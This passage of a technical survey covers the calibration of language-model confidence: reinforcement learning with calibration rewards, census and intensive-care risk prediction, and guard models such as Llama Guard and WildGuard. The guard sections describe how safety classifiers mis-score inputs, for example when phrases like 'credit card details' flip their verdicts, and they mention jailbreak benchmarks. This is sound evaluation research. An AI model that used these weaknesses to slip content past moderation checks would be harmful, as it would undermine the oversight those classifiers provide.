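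After training on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B's average ECE over five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and its average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. Ministral 8B's ECE fell by a similar proportion, from 0.439 to 0.188, but Qwen2.5 7B's fell only from 0.378 to 0.287. The gains also varied by dataset, and Llama's ECE barely changed on yes-or-no questions that need unstated reasoning steps, going from 0.147 to 0.139. Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model to state confidence in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they couldn't fine-tune this way. Llama's confidence scores had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. This setup resembles a monitor, where one model scores another's output.

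Reasoning models need a different approach, since developers train them by reinforcement learning on whether the final answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the penalty to that reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, the reward is

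c − (q − c)²

A model maximizes its average reward by giving the most likely answer and reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets exactly 0, which is never better. Under the logarithmic penalty that base models train on, an honest answer at p = 0.5 would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberate mistake would get a higher reward.

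One experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed to create uncertainty. The training used no KL penalty (β = 0), so nothing held the model's probabilities near their original values. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. These add up to 1.00 because the model's stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every question, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. RLCR produced an accuracy of 62.1%, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69.

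Damani and colleagues also tested the probability of the answer's own tokens, using the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. This probability ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. The model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it then gives the answer's tokens a probability of almost 1. On six other datasets, the stated confidence ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the token probability. RLCR's ECE on those datasets was 0.21, well below the 0.46 of ordinary reinforcement learning and the 0.40 of the base model, but far above its 0.03 on familiar questions.

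Such training is limited partly because a model can only learn from the numbers it writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 0.5, even among wrong answers. They prove that reinforcement learning adjusts a model's use of each number in proportion to how often the model already writes it. If a model writes "0.30" once in a thousand answers, even a large reward for doing so has almost no effect. In their runs of RLCR, the model mostly shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

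Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 20 times out of 50, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The average target still equals the success rate of 0.4, but the different targets give the model a signal for telling right answers from wrong ones. About 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions every time or never, so they draw the same number of examples for each target value. They train the confidence on all the answers but the reasoning only on the correct ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

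With Qwen3 8B, adding CalibSFT before RLCR cut the average ECE on eight math benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. CalibSFT alone matched RLCR's calibration on those benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.142. But on eight benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, it ranked answers worse than the original model, with an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.66. The combination did better there, although it again improved on RLCR alone mostly in calibration. The ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, while the AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

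## Scores tested against recorded outcomes: census records and patients

The training experiments above mostly tested models on questions with an answer key, which a model with enough knowledge could answer with certainty. Risk scores usually concern outcomes that the available information can't determine, such as whether a patient will survive, given only the first day's blood tests.

Predicting outcomes that the inputs don't determine is a harder test of calibration than an exam, because the model has to estimate how often such cases turn out each way. Suppose a model is always 98% confident. On an exam where it gets 96% of the answers right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by only 0.02, and it looks well calibrated. On a task where even the best possible predictor is right 82% of the time, the gap is at least 0.16. A model can also look overconfident on an exam merely because it lacks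 knowledge. Any gain in accuracy then lowers the ECE, as happened with Llama 3 8B in the experiments by Leng and colleagues.

### Seventeen models on census records

Cruz and colleagues built a test of this kind from the 2018 American Community Survey, which has responses from about 3.2 million US residents. In five tasks, they ask the model whether a person earned more than $50,000 in the past year, has a job, has public health insurance, moved house in the past year, or travels more than 20 minutes to work. The survey had already recorded these outcomes, so the tasks are not forecasts. But the model gets only a short description of the person, so it has to estimate how common the outcome is among people who fit that description.

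For income, the description lists ten facts, including age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and place of birth. The prompt also includes the information that the person is a US resident surveyed in 2018. Calibration would have no clear meaning without the country and year, because the share of 50-year-old teachers who earn more than $50,000 depends on both.

The study covered eight open models, each in a base and a tuned version, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version. The models were not trained on the tasks or shown example outcomes. For comparison, Cruz and colleagues fitted two ordinary statistical models to 1.5 million census records: logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The table gives the results of income predictions for 160,000 other people, with the token-probability score first and the stated score second.

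| Model | ECE (token / stated) | AUROC (token / stated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Yi 34B, base | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
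| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.75 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.61 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

The token-probability scores rank people well. Most have a higher AUROC than the logistic regression (0.79), and they come fairly close to XGBoost (0.90). But they are poor estimates of probability. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000, so giving everyone a score of 0.37 would produce a Brier score of 0.23. GPT-4o mini's token-probability score did slightly worse, at 0.24, despite its AUROC of 0.85. Its stated score had a Brier score of 0.16, not far from XGBoost's 0.13.

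Across the nine tuned models and five tasks, the stated score had the lower ECE in 38 of 45 comparisons and tied in one. Yi 34B accounts for four of the six exceptions and Llama 3 8B for the other two. Base models followed no clear pattern. On income, the stated score had the lower ECE for five of the eight base models and the higher ECE for three, including Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B.

Cruz and colleagues say that stated scores rank people slightly but consistently worse on four of the five tasks. They suggest that ties explain this, because the models write only a few different numbers. For the tuned models, the loss was less consistent than they describe. The stated score had the lower AUROC in 28 of the 45 comparisons, but on employment it had the higher AUROC for all nine models. On that task, Mixtral 8x22B's AUROC was 0.60 with the token-probability score and 0.87 with the stated score.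 Ties alone can't explain the differences, since the coarser stated score sometimes ranks people much better.

### What tuning did to the census scores

Cruz and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy from its average confidence to see whether it was overconfident or underconfident. On income, the token-probability scores from the base version of Llama 3 70B were underconfident by 0.07, and those from the tuned version were overconfident by 0.22. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy, at 70% and 69%, so average confidence must have risen from about 63% to about 91%. Tuning made the scores far more extreme but no better at separating high earners from low earners, with an AUROC of 0.86 for both versions.

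The tuned versions are finished releases, as in GPT-4's calibration plots, so the comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference fine-tuning. Cruz and colleagues nevertheless attribute the change to instruction tuning.

Cruz and colleagues also varied how much information Mixtral 8x7B received about each person, starting with only place of birth and race and then adding two facts at a time. With only the first two facts, a good predictor would give nearly everyone a similar score. The standard deviation of the base version's scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout, while the tuned version's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41. The tuned version's scores were less confident with fewer facts but remained polarized.

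The tuned version of Gemma 7B failed differently. It gave almost everyone a high probability of earning more than $50,000, so its accuracy was 37%, the same as the share of high earners. Its ECE of 0.61 implies an average score of about 0.98. The scores differed only slightly from one another but still ranked people well, with an AUROC of 0.84. Platt scaling, unlike temperature scaling, could correct such scores.

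Asking the tuned models for a number removed most of their average overconfidence but left large errors in some of them. The stated scores of the tuned Llama 3 70B still had an ECE of 0.25 on income. Errors can also differ between groups of people. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B's token-probability scores were on average 0.17 lower for Black people than for Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Stated scores reduced such differences for GPT-4o mini.

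A low ECE also doesn't show that a score can distinguish people who have an outcome from those who don't. In predicting who had moved house, the tuned Gemma 2B's stated score had an ECE of 0.02 but an AUROC of 0.50. Its Brier score was 0.20, the same as if it had given everyone the overall frequency. The records did contain usable information, since XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.74. On each of the five tasks, at least one language model produced well-calibrated scores, but it was a different model each time. A developer therefore needs some recorded outcomes to choose a model.

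### Answer keys, annotators and records

Medical studies of the two scores take the correct answer from an exam board, a person who reads a file, or a record of what happened. They also differ in whether the model's input contains enough information to determine that answer. If a doctor's note mentions that a patient smokes, both an annotator and a model should label the patient a smoker with near certainty. If physicians diagnose sepsis after reading a full chart, their diagnosis is also a human label, but a model that sees only blood pressure and lab results can't be sure of it. Researchers can use human labels to test calibration, but they need a record of harm to show that a score predicts harm.

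Recorded outcomes are an imperfect test of risk scores because people act on risk. A patient in great danger may survive because the staff noticed and treated the problem, so a high score followed by survival isn't necessarily a mistake. Some recorded outcomes are also decisions, such as whether to admit an emergency patient, which depends on the hospital's habits and free beds as well as on how sick the patient is.

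### Exam answers and annotated notes

*Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compares the "implicit" probability, read from the answer token, with the "explicit" probability, which the model writes, in six open models. Researchers cite the study for the superiority of token probabilities in medicine, but four of its five datasets consist of exam questions. The fifth consists of the notes of 200 patients, in which annotators had marked nine facts such as employment, marital status and tobacco use. None of the datasets records what later happened to a patient. To get questions with two options, Gu and colleagues kept the right answer and one random wrong one.

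The implicit probability had a higher AUROC than the explicit one in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium on college medicine, where the implicit probability scored 0.92 and the explicit one 0.84. The exception was Qwen2 72B on US licensing questions, where the implicit probability scored 0.895 and the explicit one 0.905. On the patient notes, the gap was between 0.01 and 0.05. The reported significance tests are weak evidence because each compares only three runs of a model at different sampling settings.

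Part of the gap arises because the models mostly wrote probabilities in multiples of ten percent. Sometimes a model gave its own chosen answer a probability below 50%. Gu and colleagues also rearranged the US questions so that option A was right only 5% of the time, to imitate a rare condition. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average share of flagged items that are positive as the threshold falls. For most models, the implicit probability's advantage on this metric grew as positives became rarer. The advantage was also larger for small models.

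These results concern ranking only, because Gu and colleagues did not measure calibration error. It is therefore unknown whether outcomes given a probability of 0.9 occurred 90% of the time. Their plots suggest that the probabilities were often wrong in this sense, as both scores clustered near the extremes even when the answer was wrong. The scores also clustered this way on the patient notes, which are private and so can't have been in the training data.

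In a later exam study, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) also measured calibration. They asked nine models 2,522 US medical licensing questions, and each model wrote an answer letter and then its confidence from 0 to 100. The median stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the probability of the answer letter. For GPT-4o, the best model on both measures, 98% of the answers above the best token-probability threshold were right, compared with 66% of those below it.

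Token probabilities also had the lower Brier score for every model, but this is a weak test for GPT-4o, the strongest model. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.89 would score about 0.10. Its stated confidence scored 0.10 and its token probability 0.09. The smaller models' Brier scores reached 0.35 for token probabilities and 0.42 for stated confidence, but most of the difference comes from GPT-4o's knowledge of medicine. On calibration error alone, some of the larger models did better with stated confidence.

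Tian and colleagues found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities for most models, which seems to conflict with these results. But they estimated the token probabilities from ten sampled answers, and they asked for a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a rating from 0 to 100. Neither study shows how the scores behave when the input doesn't determine the outcome.

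### One score on exams and on patients

In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) applied the same token-probability method to both kinds of target. MedJev is a 9-billion-parameter model based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The software reads the probabilities of the option letters in a single step and the model writes no answer, so the study includes no stated scores. On three sets of medical questions, MedJev's accuracy was between 72.5% and 80.1% and its ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063, which would suggest good calibration if these were the only tests.

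The patient tasks use hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large research database. MedJev received only information available by a set time, such as 24 hours after admission when predicting death in the hospital. The table compares MedJev with XGBoost fitted on up to 1,000 patients with known outcomes. The last column gives MedJev's ECE after Platt scaling, which doesn't change the AUROC.

| Outcome | Frequency | AUROC (MedJev / XGBoost) | ECE (before / after scaling) |
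|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 / 0.902 | 0.29 / 0.01 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 / 0.719 | 0.19 / 0.03 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 / 0.684 | 0.27 / 0.02 |
| Admission, predicted on arrival | 37.9% | 0.745 / 0.809 | 0.15 / 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours | 44.9% | 0.742 / 0.824 | 0.08 / 0.05 |

MedJev ranked patients by their risk of death at least as well as XGBoost did, but its average score was 0.312 when only 2.6% of the patients died. The difference, 0.286, equals the ECE, which is possible only if the scores were too high at practically every level. The main fault was therefore a consistent bias toward "yes". MedJev's exam ECE is based on its confidence in the chosen answer and its patient ECE on the risk score, so the two aren't strictly the same quantity. But MedJev gave patients an average survival probability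 of about 69% when 97% survived, which is a large error on either definition.

Lee and colleagues had adapted MedJev to doctors' notes from the same hospital database, which may have helped it on these patients. The adaptation can't have helped it much to rank patients by risk of death, since the original Qwen3.5 model had an AUROC of 0.899 without it. Both language models did worse than XGBoost at predicting hospital admission, which depends on local practice.

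Recalibration needs outcomes from the same hospital. A temperature fitted on one set of exam questions didn't transfer to other medical questions, and it raised the ECE on a set of published case reports from 0.071 to 0.112. With 50 labeled patients, Platt scaling reduced the ECE for deaths to about 0.03, but scoring every patient zero would give an ECE of 0.026, and a typical sample of 50 patients contains only one or two deaths. The ECE of 0.007 in the main results is better than that of the all-zero score.

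*ViSTA* (2026) also found extreme token probabilities. It gave language models patient measurements as charts or text and tested how well they predicted kidney injury and death. A 9-billion-parameter model that read the charts had large calibration errors when predicting death, which the paper attributes to biases toward particular answers. Unlike MedJev, the model also ranked patients poorly, which recalibration alone can't fix.

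### Both scores for the same patients

Few studies have directly compared the two scores on patients. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) did so with 660 hospital patients and two tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. The models estimated the chance of sepsis, arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) or heart failure from each patient's age, vital signs and lab results. Physicians had established the diagnoses by reviewing the charts, so the targets are expert labels, but the data given to the models doesn't determine them.

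Neither score could rank the patients, with an average AUROC of 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated ones. But the token probabilities had lower ECE for both models and all three diagnoses (0.07 to 0.25, against 0.25 to 0.77 for the stated scores).

That apparent advantage is accidental, because every token-probability score lay between 0.323 and 0.337. The ECE therefore mostly reflects how far a constant score of 0.33 lies from the frequency of each diagnosis. It was lowest for sepsis, whose frequency of 43% was the closest to that score, and highest for heart failure, whose frequency of 11% was the farthest. The stated scores were just as uninformative but less stable. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description, the ECE of Llama's stated score for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Knowing a patient's sex can't improve predictions of heart failure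 that much, so the scores must have moved toward the overall frequency for most patients at once.

The descriptions did contain useful information. When Gao and colleagues fed the models' internal representations of the text into an XGBoost classifier, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 for sepsis with Mistral. The narrow range of the token probabilities is also odd, because tuned models usually give extreme ones. It may be partly due to how the study extracted or normalized the probabilities. The study is therefore weak evidence against token probabilities in general.

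### Why TRIAGE reads the token

Developers of clinical systems have to choose a score despite this thin evidence. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, chose the token probability for a system that estimates a patient's risk and explains it in words. They justify this choice partly by citing Gu and colleagues, whose result supports it only indirectly because it comes from exam answers and annotated notes.

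Further evidence comes from recorded deaths among 3,228 intensive-care patients. When the models stated a probability without reasoning first, each model's seven most common numbers made up 75% of the scores from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 87% of those from Qwen3 14B. The token probabilities took 1,375 different values for gpt-oss-120b and 137 for Qwen3, and the seven most common covered only 10.5% and 14% of the patients. A finer score is useful only if the extra differences track risk, since random digits would also break ties.

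Their other reason is that ordinary fine-tuning on patients who lived or died directly adjusts the probability of the right label. The records contain no probabilities that a model could be trained to state, and training it to write "1" for each death would teach it to state only extremes. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can train stated numbers, but object that it learns only from numbers the model happens to write. Li and colleagues' tokenized Brier score avoids this objection because it trains all the possible numbers at once, so the advantage of token probabilities here is that they are more convenient to train.

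The advantage of finer scores disappears if the model reasons before it answers. Without reasoning, the models' confidence in their verdicts was spread between 0.5 and 1. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's confidence never fell below 0.9998 for any patient. Jang and colleagues call this risk polarization. In 72% of the cases, gpt-oss-120b wrote a verdict just before the answer token, such as that the patient was likely to die, so the token probability measured little more than whether the model would repeat itself. The reasoning also tended to cite evidence for only one outcome.

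TRIAGE trains a 4-billion-parameter model to avoid both problems. The model writes the evidence for survival and the evidence for death separately, in either order, and then gives a one-token decision without first writing a summary. The probability of that token is the risk score. Jang and colleagues tested TRIAGE on four datasets for predicting death in the hospital and one for predicting sepsis within the next six hours. Compared with the strongest earlier method based on a language model, its average AUPRC, which measures ranking, was 17% higher, and its average ECE, which measures calibration error, was 83% lower. But TRIAGE was trained on thousands of recorded outcomes, and Jang and colleagues didn't compare it with an equally trained model that writes out a risk estimate.

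Jang and colleagues used token probabilities for a model trained to produce them, but preferred stated probabilities for untrained reasoning models. Asking those models for a verdict many times and counting how often they predicted death took about 30 responses per patient to match the AUPRC of a single stated probability.

### Stated risks of death under four prompts

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested only stated probabilities. Through the ChatGPT website, they gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for the probability of death in the hospital. One prompt asked only for the probability, a second added examples of patients who had died, a third asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a fourth combined examples and reasoning. According to the records,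 86 of the patients (19.7%) died.

The prompt hardly affected how well the language model ranked patients. Its AUROC was between 0.861 and 0.874, somewhat below the 0.913 of an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients. The level of the scores varied more, both between prompts and between the two models. Kuo and colleagues looked for the threshold that best balances the share of deaths caught against the share of survivors wrongly flagged. It was between 0.74 and 0.88 for the language model, depending on the prompt, and 0.16 for XGBoost.

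They did no formal calibration analysis and warn against reading these thresholds as proof of miscalibration, but the best threshold for a calibrated score should be close to the overall death rate, here about 0.20. To see why, let π be the share of patients who die. Flagging one more patient, who dies with probability p, raises the share of deaths caught in proportion to p/π and the share of survivors flagged in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − π). The flag is worthwhile when the first ratio is larger, which happens exactly when p is greater than π. XGBoost's threshold is close to 0.20. The language model's thresholds suggest that patients with a stated risk around 0.8 died about 20% of the time.

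The stated risks were also too high at a threshold of 0.5. With the examples-only prompt, the reported rates imply that 301 of the 435 patients had a stated risk of at least 0.5, and that 85 of them (28%) died. If the scores had been calibrated, at least half of them would have died. The examples may have raised the stated risks, since they were all of patients who died. Kuo and colleagues also submitted all the patients in a single request, so the model's number for one patient may have depended on the others. When the prompt combined the same kind of examples with step-by-step reasoning, only 192 patients had a stated risk of at least 0.5, and 40% of them died. Changing only the prompt would therefore have meant 109 fewer alarms at a hospital that raised an alarm at 0.5.

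## Guard models that score content by the probability of "unsafe"

Many chat services use guard models to check users' messages and the assistant's replies. A guard's output begins with a label, so scoring a text by the label's token probability takes almost no extra computation. Guards are trained mainly on annotators' labels, so their scores estimate whether a rater would object to a text rather than whether the text would cause harm.

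### How Llama Guard produces a score

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later guards follow. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team had labeled. The guard's input contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the output format. The guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prescribes the same two-line format for Llama Guard 4.

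"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the verdict takes one token, and the probability of "unsafe" at that position is the score. A developer can then choose a threshold to suit the service. Inan and colleagues couldn't compute the AUPRC, their measure of ranking, for GPT-4 as a moderator because it returned only verdicts, without probabilities.

The categories are part of the input, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. To teach the model to follow the list, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from some training examples and changed the label to "safe". A developer can also score each category separately by listing only that category, so that "unsafe" means a violation of it.

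The score is easy to misread. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2 tells developers to take the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" probability, with a threshold of 0.5. But when the guard writes "safe", that probability is its confidence in "safe", not the risk score. Meta's card for *Llama Guard 3 8B* repeats the advice. That model starts its output with a blank line, as LuisVasquezBSC explains in *Tutorial* on Hugging Face, so code that reads the first position gets the probability of whitespace. Appending the blank line to the input and reading the probability of "unsafe" at the next position gives the risk score, whichever label the guard then writes. For a reply about stopping a process in Linux, this gave a score of 0.00004.

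### Nine guards on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guards on seven sets of user prompts, four sets of responses, and one set of jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the guards' confidence in their verdicts. The best average ECE for prompts was 0.144, from the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and the best for responses was 0.114, from MD-Judge, a guard that checks only responses. On one of the prompt sets, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 0.9. Liu and colleagues describe the guards as overconfident, except for MD-Judge and the two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard.

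The Llama Guards also lean toward "safe". On the WildGuardMix test set, the three versions flagged only 2% to 4% of the safe prompts but missed 35% to 61% of the unsafe ones. Temperature scaling can't correct this lean.

WildGuard's result on the jailbreak prompts is the most striking, with an ECE of 0.349 despite an F1 score of 0.928. If both figures describe the same verdicts, most of that calibration error came from underconfidence. The F1 score equals 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of unsafe prompts caught and E is the number of errors of either kind. An F1 of 0.928 means that E is about 0.155 × C, so at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 0.21 of the 0.349 must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

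Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 0.092 on responses from Qwen and 0.373 on responses from Koala, an older open chatbot. Each model contributed only 33 to 69 responses, which Liu and colleagues sorted into 15 bins. With so few responses per bin, even a perfectly calibrated guard would show a sizable ECE, so the differences are less certain than they look.

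The probability of a label token can be a well-calibrated score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for images and text that outputs only a label and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043. Scaling with a single temperature reduces this to 0.015. For the guard that reasons before giving a label, 99.8% of the scores are 0 or 1, similar to the polarized scores Jang and colleagues found for deaths in intensive care.

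### A blank message and the word "unsafe"

Liu and colleagues looked for bias in the label token itself by giving six guard models a user message containing only a space, and then one containing only the word "unsafe". The table shows the probability of "unsafe", converted from the probability of "safe" that they report.

| Guard | Single space | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 0.818 |
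| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 0.165 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.469 |
| Aegis, defensive | 0.706 | 0.905 |
| Aegis, permissive | 0.469 | 0.835 |
| WildGuard | 0.005 | 0.080 |

The guards' scores for a blank message vary widely. WildGuard gives it a 0.005 probability of being unsafe, while the defensive Aegis guard gives it 0.706. A blank message is harmless, so of these two scores only WildGuard's is defensible.

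The word raises the log-odds of "unsafe" by 2.6 for Llama Guard and by 2.9 for both Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard. The verdicts of the last two stay "safe" in the second column because their scores start further from the threshold. The same increase could change their verdicts on a borderline message, since adding 2.9 to the log-odds takes a score from 0.20 to 0.82.

In a related test, three Llama Guard models judged whether the assistant's response was safe after it had been replaced with a space. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 0.63 when the user's prompt was safe and 0.16 when the prompt was unsafe. The other two models behaved similarly. A refusal of a dangerous request may therefore get a high risk score because of the request.

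*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found the same sensitivity in newer guards. It revealed prompts to each guard a tenth at a time and recorded the score at every step. Guards that predict a label token often jumped from a low score to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict. The paper attributes this to the training, which rewards any feature that separates the two labels and doesn't require the model to account for the rest of the text.

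LLaDA-Guard measures how well a label predicts the message, rather than how well the message predicts the label. It uses a language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides 15% of the message's tokens and measures how well the model predicts them when told that the message is unsafe, then when told that it is safe. It repeats this with three random selections of tokens. The difference between the two log probabilities serves as the log-odds of "unsafe", so every hidden token contributes to the score. Across several held-out benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard was better calibrated than Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with an average ECE of 0.088 against 0.138, but its ranking was slightly worse, with an average AUPRC of 0.927 against 0.941.

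### Contextual calibration

If a guard model favors one label before it is given any content, one could measure that bias and subtract it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) proposed this for GPT-3, whose answers changed with the choice and order of the examples in its prompt. The method was meant to improve GPT-3's answers, not to make its probabilities accurate measures of confidence.

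The procedure needs no labeled data and takes three steps. First, one runs the usual prompt with a content-free input, such as "N/A", in place of the real one, and records the probability of each label. In one prompt about the tone of reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, when 50% would be neutral. Next, one divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the content-free input. Finally, one rescales the results to add up to 1. For two labels, this is the same as subtracting log-odds:

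corrected log-odds = log-odds for the item − log-odds for the content-free input

Suppose Llama Guard gives a message a score of 0.40 and a single space a score of 0.245. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability for the message by its probability for the space, which gives 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63 for "unsafe" and 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79 for "safe". The corrected score is 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.79) = 0.67, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. Contextual calibration adds the offset that temperature scaling lacks, but it doesn't shrink extreme scores.

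The result depends on the content-free input. In Zhao and colleagues' test on reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. They chose to average over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string.

Contextual calibration also has a problem in principle when used for moderation, because it forces the score of a blank message to 0.5 even though a blank message is safe. A score of 0.5 is right for a blank review, which is neither positive nor negative. WildGuard gives a space a score of 0.005, so after calibration every message that originally scored above 0.005 becomes "unsafe".

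Liu and colleagues used a single space as the content-free input and concluded that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. The averages behind the conclusion about prompts include two benchmarks that contain only unsafe prompts, where any shift toward "unsafe" looks like an improvement. The table separates these two from the four benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe prompts, and omits XSTest because it was used to fit the temperatures. Each cell gives the average ECE without correction, with temperature scaling, and with contextual calibration.

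| Guard | Mixed benchmarks | Benchmarks with only unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.196 / 0.190 / 0.163 | 0.504 / 0.493 / 0.457 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.228 / 0.222 / 0.241 | 0.284 / 0.277 / 0.149 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.206 / 0.206 / 0.228 | 0.082 / 0.096 / 0.043 |
| Aegis, defensive | 0.188 / 0.200 / 0.149 | 0.301 / 0.307 / 0.382 |
| Aegis, permissive | 0.148 / 0.163 / 0.149 | 0.380 / 0.378 / 0.369 |
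| WildGuard | 0.213 / 0.200 / 0.357 | 0.054 / 0.070 / 0.002 |

On the mixed benchmarks, each method beats the other for three of the six guards, and contextual calibration clearly improves on no correction for only two. After correction, WildGuard labels almost everything "unsafe", which explains both its near-perfect 0.002 on unsafe prompts and its poor 0.357 on mixed ones. The defensive Aegis guard gives a single space a score above 0.5, so the correction moves its scores toward "safe", which helps on mixed prompts and hurts on unsafe ones.

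Contextual calibration helps most when a guard's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" on blank input matches its bias on real traffic. The two matched for the Llama Guards on the WildGuardMix prompts, where the guards missed many unsafe prompts. A temperature fitted on 100 labeled examples from the same source reduced Llama Guard 2's ECE from 0.268 to 0.199, while contextual calibration reduced it to 0.153 without any labels. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, however, contextual calibration raised Llama Guard 2's ECE from 0.137 to 0.394. Developers need some labeled traffic to tell whether the method will help, which weakens the main argument for a method that needs no labels.

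For responses, temperature scaling gave the lower average ECE for seven of the nine guards. MD-Judge, the best calibrated guard, had its lowest ECE with no correction, and contextual calibration raised it from 0.114 to 0.333. *Batch Calibration* (2023) offers a likely reason for such failures. When a task compares two texts, replacing both with "N/A" makes them match, so a model asked whether an answer follows from a question leans toward yes. A guard may likewise treat a blank reply to a blank message as a particular kind of conversation instead of no conversation.

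### Separate scores for several kinds of harm

The second line of a guard's output, which lists the categories, is harder to turn into scores. Suppose a guard writes "unsafe" with probability 0.80. It then lists either S1 (violent crimes) first, with probability 0.70, or S3 (sex crimes) first, with probability 0.30. After S1, it adds S3 with probability 0.40 and otherwise stops. Software that picks the most likely token at each step will produce "unsafe, S1". S3 gets no score because it never appears, even though the guard would often list it if its output were sampled.

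*Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) proposes scoring a category by summing the probabilities of all outputs that contain it. In the example, S3 can follow S1, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.22, or come first, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, so its score is 0.46. The paper compares this marginal probability with two simpler scores: the probability of the category token at the point where the guard writes it, and the product of all token probabilities up to that point.

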